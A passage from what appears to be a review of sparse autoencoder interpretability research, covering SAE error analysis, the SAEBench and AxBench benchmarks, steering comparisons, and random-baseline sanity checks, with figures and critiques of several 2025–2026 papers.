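If an activation x contains a feature that the SAE has never learned, the error includes that feature at whatever strength it has in x, and B can predict it perfectly. A threshold produces a different kind of error. If a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1, an input of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.8 and an input of 2 leaves none. No linear function fits this pattern. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the predictable part contains features the SAE could still learn, and that ordinary SAEs may never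 capture the rest.

Several of their results support this. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed fixed. Larger SAEs reduced only the predictable part and mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The researchers also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are real but small. Both parts also raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless.

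Adding Bx back would correct much of the error without explaining it, because B takes in the whole activation and does not identify the missing features. Engels and colleagues also tried a more powerful way of choosing which latents to activate. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error using the SAEs of earlier components.

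In a side check, the predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation itself, so reconstructions from these SAEs partly subtract the original activation. This matters for the choice of random baseline because Lee and Heimersheim had excluded directions that subtract the activation, on the grounds that SAE errors need not do so. For Gemma's SAEs, a fair baseline may lie between their new baseline and the one they rejected.

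The errors also contain information that models use. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Removing the errors from the circuit destroyed its performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers fully recovered it. The errors may therefore hold intermediate results that later SAEs represent properly. The researchers tried to test this with another kind of SAE, but problems during training stopped them.

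### Reconstruction scores in 2026

By 2026, few specialists would treat low reconstruction error as enough evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists KL divergence alongside squared error and loss recovered, as Gurnee had recommended, though other researchers may have adopted KL divergence for their own reasons. Zero ablation remains a common baseline.

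*Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows one way to make the percentage of loss recovered more informative, by adding a baseline without an SAE. Its ordinary SAEs recover 97% to 99% of the loss. A second type, which first discards a "quiet" part of each activation, recovers 89% to 94%. Removing the quiet part without using an SAE gives 92% to 95%, so the SAE itself causes little of the second type's shortfall.

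*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 1.03, which means the model predicted text better with the reconstructions than with its own activations. The paper presents this as a new effect and shows that it persists when the method chooses its layer without using the right answer. The effect may help improve a model but, like a circuit score above 100%, it departs from the model's own behaviour.

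*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against relying on reconstruction error. It compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and tests how well the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect. Across 1,800 results for each of three tasks, reconstruction error had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with mistakes about the direction of the combined effect. The paper's own measure, based on the latents' effects, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the same mistakes. Six SAEs in one place are a small sample, but Gurnee had raised the same concern about reconstruction error in 2024.

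In his exchange with the commenters, Bloom had also suggested training many SAEs on the same model to see whether they agreed, much as DNA sequencing laboratories repeat a measurement many times. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured agreement between SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the SAEs' reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when their learned directions agreed no better than random ones. The directions kept growing more alike for over 1,000 further epochs, and the average similarity between matching directions eventually reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level.

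## SAEBench and AxBench: shared tests for sparse autoencoders

Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful latents, so researchers who invent a new type of SAE need another way to show that it is better. Until 2025 they had several partial tests but no common one. Most researchers evaluated their own designs, and their main result was usually lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, measured by L0 (the average number of latents active on a token).

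Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so there is no correct list to check an SAE's latents against. A useless SAE can also score well on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. An SAE with unlimited latents, one for every activation the model produces, would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but a person would learn nothing from it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and combines eight measures into one test suite.

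### What the eight measures compute

- Loss recovered is the familiar reconstruction score, with zero ablation as its baseline.
- Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a usable description. A language model reads texts on which the latent fires and describes what they share. It then sees 14 other sequences, ten random and four on which the latent fires, and uses the description to pick out the active ones. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 latents. Answering "none of them" every time would already be right about 71% of the time, unless the latent also fires on some of the random sequences.
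- Sparse probing looks for the single latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a known property, such as being in French. It then trains a classifier on that latent alone. There are 35 such yes-or-no tasks.
- Feature absorption measures how often a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its job.
- RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave others alone. If latent values from "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.
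- Unlearning sets latents that fire on texts about hazardous biology to negative values. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls while it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so that it learns gender along with profession. Zeroing the latents most closely tied to gender should make it better at telling the professions apart on balanced data.
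- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several categories. Zeroing the latents tied to one category should harm that category's classifier and leave the others intact.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (best accuracy − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, the edit raises this to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, then SCR is 0.5. TPP is the average loss of accuracy for the intended category minus the average loss for the others. (The formula in the appendix has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores.)

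### Why a latent for "starts with S" misses some words

Feature absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Let s be the direction a model uses for "this word starts with S", and w the direction for everything else about the word "snake". Suppose both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the activation for "snake" is s + w. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

| Active latents | Activity | Sparsity penalty |
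| --- | --- | --- |
| "Starts with S" (s) and "snake" (w) | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "Snake" alone, in direction (s + w)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

The second way gives a lower training loss, so training tends to produce it. The "snake" latent absorbs the information about the first letter, and the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "snake" but still fires on other words. Someone who looks at the texts that activate the "starts with S" latent most strongly will see only words that start with S and give it a sensible label, but anyone who uses it as a detector will miss an arbitrary set of words. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent of this kind that fires on 95% of the tokens it should. The same thing can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

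Chanin and others had described absorption in 2024, using first letters because the right answer is always known. Their original measure depended on what happened to the model's spelling when they ablated a latent, so it worked only in early and middle layers. The SAEBench version works in any layer:

1. Train a linear classifier for each letter on the model's own activations. Its direction, p, serves as the true direction for "starts with S".
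2. Find the latent that best predicts the letter by itself. Add further latents only if they clearly improve the prediction. These are the main latents.
3. Take the test words that the classifier gets right and on which the main latents supply less of p than the model's activation contains. For each, compute what share of the SAE's representation of the letter comes from other latents.

In symbols, the score for a word is

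A ÷ (A + M)

where M is the sum of aᵢ(dᵢ·p) over the main latents and A is the same sum over the absorbing ones. Here aᵢ is a latent's activity and dᵢ its direction. In the "snake" example p equals s, so the absorbing latent contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1, the main latent contributes 0, and the score is 1. If the main latent had fired weakly and contributed 0.25, with 0.75 from the other, the score would be 0.75. All other words score 0. The benchmark averages over the test words that the classifier gets right and reports 1 minus the result, so that higher is better.

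The method can require a latent to have a minimum similarity to p before it counts as absorbing, but the published settings put this minimum at −1, which excludes nothing. Any other active latent with a positive component along p therefore counts, even if it has nothing to do with spelling, so the scores may overstate absorption somewhat.

### Who built the benchmark

Karvonen and Rager, both independent researchers, led the project, and people without a laboratory job did most of the work. The two worked within the MATS research programme, with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and computing time from the company Lambda. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, two of the field's best-known researchers, supervised them. Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom, who had already built much of Neuronpedia and SAELens, worked on the infrastructure, and Lin put an interactive browser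 for the results on Neuronpedia.

The team trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain differences in score. Scoring one SAE on every test takes about 110 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation, so a student could test a new design. The appendix text gives 65 minutes, but that figure leaves out RAVEL.

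### Matryoshka SAEs

The clearest result concerned Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask, Nanda and others had introduced shortly before. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct an activation with all its latents together. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do so with only the first few latents, then with a larger group that includes those, and so on:

loss = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. This should discourage absorption. If the "snake" latent is not in the first group, the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "snake", because nothing else in the group can supply that information. The price is a worse reconstruction with the full dictionary.

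At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and the original ReLU design. Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven on this standard comparison, but in the usual range of sparsity it was best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put its lead at 30–40% on some of them, including absorption and SCR. Larger dictionaries worsened absorption for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka. Reconstruction was also a poor guide to other designs. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-anneal SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

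Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual measures do not reliably improve practical performance. The measures clearly disagree, though some of the tests are only loosely practical. Unlearning is the closest to a real use, but Gemma-2-2B scored well enough to make testing worthwhile on only one of the available question sets. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that methods without SAEs beat SAEs on several tasks.

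Matryoshka's lead often disappeared when L0 exceeded 200, and its SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. The main text describes Matryoshka as the only design that separates features better as dictionaries grow, but an appendix figure caption reports that ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR. The benchmark was meant to stop inventors from judging their own designs, but Nanda supervised it and also co-wrote the Matryoshka paper. This overlap is less of a problem because anyone can check the result with the released SAEs and code.

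### Testing SAEs where the right answer is known

A synthetic test can supply the missing answer key. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended SAELens to generate artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at once. Most belong to hierarchies in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does. The researchers never give the SAE the directions. After training, they pair its latents with true features to maximize total similarity, then average the pairs' cosine similarities, which would give a perfect SAE a score of 1.

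They trained SAEs of five types with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. This supports the earlier result with different evidence, although the artificial data contain the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka training is meant to handle. The Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It achieved better reconstruction by exploiting overlap between the directions, without learning the true features.

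No SAE design was perfect. The data follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on them would be much weaker evidence about how an SAE performs on a real model, because real activations may not be sums of fixed directions.

### An audit by one of the benchmark's builders

David Chanin, who had helped to implement the absorption measure, then examined five of the others: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, started by scoring the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Nothing about the SAE changed, so any difference between runs was noise. From the spread he worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

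| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With TPP at 50 latents, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another before a single run could separate them.

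SCR and TPP did worse on the other checks. When Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training and zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. He also compared 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with an ideal SAE that contained the true features. With 10 latents zeroed, the ideal SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions was 0.65 at 10 latents, −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. TPP had essentially no correlation with recovery at 10 latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

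These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka came first. The main SAEBench comparison zeroed 20 latents, a number between one setting where SCR roughly tracked quality and another where SCR tended to move in the opposite direction to quality. Results on sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption and the synthetic test still favour Matryoshka, so the ranking probably holds, but with less evidence than before. Chanin did not audit absorption, which he regards as a test for one specific fault.

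He also tested whether the suite could guide small design choices, which is what most researchers would use it for. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance, and four of the seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored highest in each repetition. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure he tested. But sparse probing scores can be so close to the maximum that they hide differences between SAEs. On synthetic data, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Comparisons with random baselines have since raised a separate doubt about some of these measures.

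In October 2026, two researchers at Purdue University objected to the way such scores are averaged. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* starts from the complaint that nobody had stated what the measures are jointly for. Its authors propose that latents should form a set of basic units for explanation, ideally with one latent for each concept. Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, but a few latents do much more than the rest. The authors define the dominance of latent i on an input x as

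ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| ÷ Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the latent's activity. In hundreds of SAEs, including those released with SAEBench, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of all activity, and in some SAEs over 30%. The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more redundant than others. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 will usually contain none of the top ten, so an SAE can get a good average even if the latents that matter most in an explanation are poor. Sparser SAEs tended to be more dominated by a few latents, in 17 of 18 combinations of design and size for GPT-2 small. This could mean that stronger sparsity penalties partly concentrate activity instead of dividing it into finer concepts.

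### AxBench: steering against simply asking

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs are better than other methods at steering, in which the model has to answer an instruction while including a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the team was at Stanford, and two members, Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, had also defended distributed alignment search in the dispute over subspace patching.

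They took 500 concepts for each test site from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing, and neither does one that only repeats the concept's name. These were the average scores:

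| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoReFT and LoRA are efficient forms of fine-tuning. The last three rows add a direction to the activations. The difference in means is the simplest of these:

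v = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

Prompting beat every method that steers with directions at all four sites. Only LoReFT scored higher than prompting, by 0.003 at one site. SAEs scored lower than a difference of two averages at every site, but they did better than four other steering methods, including steering with directions found by linear probes. The AxBench paper itself introduced ReFT-r1, the best of the direction-based methods.

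Wu and colleagues also tested detection, or deciding whether a text contains a concept. The score was the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means averaged 0.942 and the labelled SAE latents 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose a better latent for each concept raised the SAE score to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 from a classifier that only counted words. But the newly chosen latents steered slightly worse than the original ones, averaging 0.157 compared with 0.165, so a latent that detects a concept better does not necessarily steer better.

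AxBench put SAEs at some disadvantage. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, while the SAE had only a label, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of its result. For the 2B model, they also had to steer the instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the base model. These are good reasons to doubt that AxBench measured the best SAEs can do. The results still matter to someone who wants to control a model today, since the released SAEs and labels were the ones people had.

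### The reply: choose different latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing latents by the wrong evidence. They distinguish between input features, which respond to certain tokens, and output features, which make the model write certain tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a layer 8 latent fires on the word "primary". Turning it up has no useful effect, and turning it up further makes the model repeat "school". A layer 22 latent promotes words for hair, though other tokens activate it. At a suitable strength, it makes the model write a normal sentence about a girl's messy hair.

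To find output features, Arad and colleagues first multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should promote most. They then run the model on "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and take the highest-ranked of those tokens. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. It needs no examples of the concept. In a random sample of latents from every layer, high output scores were most common in late layers, and few latents had both a high output score and a strong response to matching input. This explains why choosing latents by the texts that activate them most works badly for steering.

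On AxBench with the 9B model, discarding latents with low output scores helped:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

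Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with the published AxBench scores. In their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Something else in their setup, perhaps how they set the steering strength, must account for the rest. The table's caption also puts SAEs at 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, but ReFT-r1 and prompting both scored higher than LoRA.

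The filter probably also made the task easier. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent, so discarding a latent seems to discard its concept too. The filtered averages would then cover only concepts that an SAE can steer, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The reply does show that latents differ greatly in how well they steer and that a test that takes little compute can predict this. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result.

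Later papers propose other ways to choose latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks them by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token and reports better steering than with the output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that lower-scoring latents that point in a similar direction to a trained probe can steer about as well as those with the highest statistical scores, so taking the top-scoring latents is not the best choice.

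A second reply changed the labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with the tags that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, then kept the best 50 matches per forum. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench. So the original low scores were reproducible, and better latents and labels accounted for much of the improvement. But the new concepts were also simpler. Prompting scored higher on them too, and still outperformed the SAE latents, so comparing the new SAE scores with the old LoRA scores is unfair to LoRA.

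Jørgensen and Hansen also misdescribe AxBench as using one steering strength for all latents, and present their own choice of a strength for each latent as a change. Wu and colleagues had already chosen the strength separately for every concept, though from fewer trial answers. Jørgensen and Hansen make modest claims about steering's practical use, calling it a form of "controlled damage". They think it is more valuable as a way to check labels, because a latent that makes a model write about baseball probably has something to do with baseball.

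### Do SAE labels help to predict what a model will do?

A label could still help people understand behaviour, even if prompting controls it better. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. They looked for surprising answers in ordinary conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause.

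In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which computes a random number below "max" and adds "min" to it. The model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. Errors of this kind appeared in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", only one attempt in 30 was wrong, so the misleading names had caused the error.

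Each such experiment tested whether an edit would change the behaviour, which gave a question with a known answer. The researchers counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it changed it by at most 15. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, these questions and gave it the conversation and the proposed edit. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The SAE tool listed the 15 most active latents at up to 32 chosen tokens, with their labels. The other two tools described activations in plain language.

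None of the tools improved the predictions over using the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Another model spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. Such tools had helped in earlier, easier tests, which used models fine-tuned to hide a particular habit. That narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

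The tools affected the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. Descriptions from one of the plain-language tools explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The result applies only to tools that read activations. The researchers excluded steering and patching because a predictor that can change the model could run something close to the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

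## Random baselines that score nearly as well as trained autoencoders

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another, so it can rank them without showing whether even the best one learned anything important. To check this, researchers can run a null test, in which they replace the part of a method that should have learned something with random numbers, leave the rest unchanged and compute the score again. If the score barely falls, the original score is not evidence that the learned part found anything, though the method may still have found something real.

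The best-known precedent in interpretability is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. Some popular methods produced nearly the same picture after the researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, so those pictures could not explain what the classifier had learned.

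Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran one experiment on artificial data with known features and another on open-weight language models, whose true features are unknown.

### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

For the artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. That is 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as in the SAEs they trained on language models. Each artificial activation is

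x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version all features were equally common. In the other, the commonest appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active, so they could in principle have matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

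| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

When some features occurred more often than others, the three weaker types explained about 71% of the variance but found few features beyond the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

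TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in the artificial data, whereas BatchTopK SAEs recovered only three. The difference between the methods is small: TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. So training for sparse reconstruction doesn't inevitably fail to recover features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable on artificial data. They regard its success as an artefact of that setting, because TopK SAEs with frozen parts also score well on a real model. But if those scores can't distinguish a trained SAE from a partly frozen one, they also can't show that TopK failed to find features in the real model.

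The task is hard for an SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theory according to which a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with far fewer dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, 20 active features would need 400 dimensions, and the data have 100. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so it probably shares much of this difficulty. That doesn't make the test unfair, because by the same rough measure an SAE with 160 active latents would need 25,600 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304.

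A more realistic objection is that the artificial features were independent of one another. The current version of the paper answers this with results on SynthSAEBench, the generator by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that includes hierarchies of features. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between features and their closest latents:

| SAE type, 20 active latents | Variance explained | Recovery |
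| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues take this as confirmation that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good feature recovery. The gap between the two columns supports them, but both columns rank the four types in the same order, so better reconstruction went with better recovery. It is also surprising that Matryoshka came last, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on data from the same generator. The matching method may explain the conflict, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with a single feature, while Korznikov and colleagues let several features share a closest latent. Training settings could also matter. Until someone reconciles the two rankings, there is reason to be wary of both.

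### Three partly frozen autoencoders

On real models there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* gives every latent a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. Only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent.
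- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts from random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and others used layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. Each was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPU.

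In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues compare baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The last two measures come from SAEBench, where causal editing is called RAVEL. The interpretability test is also similar to SAEBench's, but it uses 200 latents from each SAE and 100 texts for each latent, half of which activated it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the latents' descriptions and sorted the texts.

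These figures do not all belong to the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder evidently supplied the interpretability score, which the main text gives as 0.88, and it also supplied the causal editing score. The sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, in layer 12 of Gemma, are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
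| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline scored nearly as well as the trained autoencoders on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing with one latent, and the frozen decoder was 0.17 behind on causal editing. All three baselines fell further behind when the probe could use five latents. The researchers also drew the frozen decoder's directions with the same correlations as real activations, so the directions carried some information about the data. With plain random directions, the frozen decoder explained only 43% of the variance.

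Each baseline still trains half of the SAE, so it matters which half a measure uses. Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder determines. Chanin therefore left SAEs with scrambled decoders out of part of his audit, since sparse probing would have given them exactly the same score as intact ones. The frozen decoder's 0.69 is likewise the score of a trained encoder paired with random decoder directions. The frozen encoder is a better null here. It scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.721 for the trained SAE, so random encoder weights were enough for about 62% of the improvement over guessing. That is still a serious problem for the measure. Korznikov and colleagues' plausible explanation is that, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

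Interpretability scores also depend on when a latent fires, and the frozen encoder did much worse on them. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some of the frozen encoder's latents had sensible descriptions, such as names of sports teams, but only baselines with a trained encoder came close to the trained SAE on interpretability.

The causal editing score has a different weakness. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE in Llama, whose training collapsed, explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527, so the measure barely distinguishes the two at that site. The scores in layer 19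 of Gemma fell in a similarly narrow range. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 in the table is also less impressive when measured from 0.5, since its gain is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

The current version also tests the Llama gaps for statistical significance. On causal editing, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all eight comparisons with fully frozen encoders or decoders, but not in either of the two comparisons with soft-frozen ones. The evidence that baselines match trained SAEs therefore comes mostly from the soft-frozen decoder.

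### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions it allows a lot of movement. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f some direction worth learning. The two are almost certainly close to right angles, because random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The latent can then move to

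d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the one that happens to start nearest to f has a similarity of about 0.09 and can reach about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an SAE could hardly have learned real features. They calculate that the chance that any latent could reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but requiring an exact match sets too high a standard, since a latent with a similarity of 0.67 to a feature already carries a great deal of information about it.

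The paper's own results support the objection. Starting from the same kind of random directions, the fully frozen decoder explained 43.0% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 78.5% and the trained SAE 85.2%. Allowing the directions limited movement therefore closed 84% of the gap between the fully frozen decoder and the trained SAE. It also raised the causal editing score from 0.562 to 0.728. Calling the soft-frozen decoder a random baseline is misleading.

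The researchers chose 0.8 after tracking how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE trained. After 5% of its training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. After 10%, the similarities to the starting directions clustered near 0.8. The researchers call this "lazy training", meaning that many tiny adjustments reduce the error without giving the latents new meanings. This suggests that the soft-frozen decoder is more like an SAE stopped early in training than an untrained one.

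The comparison is still useful because latents that can't get closer than about 0.67 to most directions were as good for causal editing as latents free to point anywhere, and almost as easy to describe. These scores therefore can't show that a trained SAE has found the model's features precisely, as researchers often want to claim, though they also don't show that training achieved nothing.

### What the researchers withdrew

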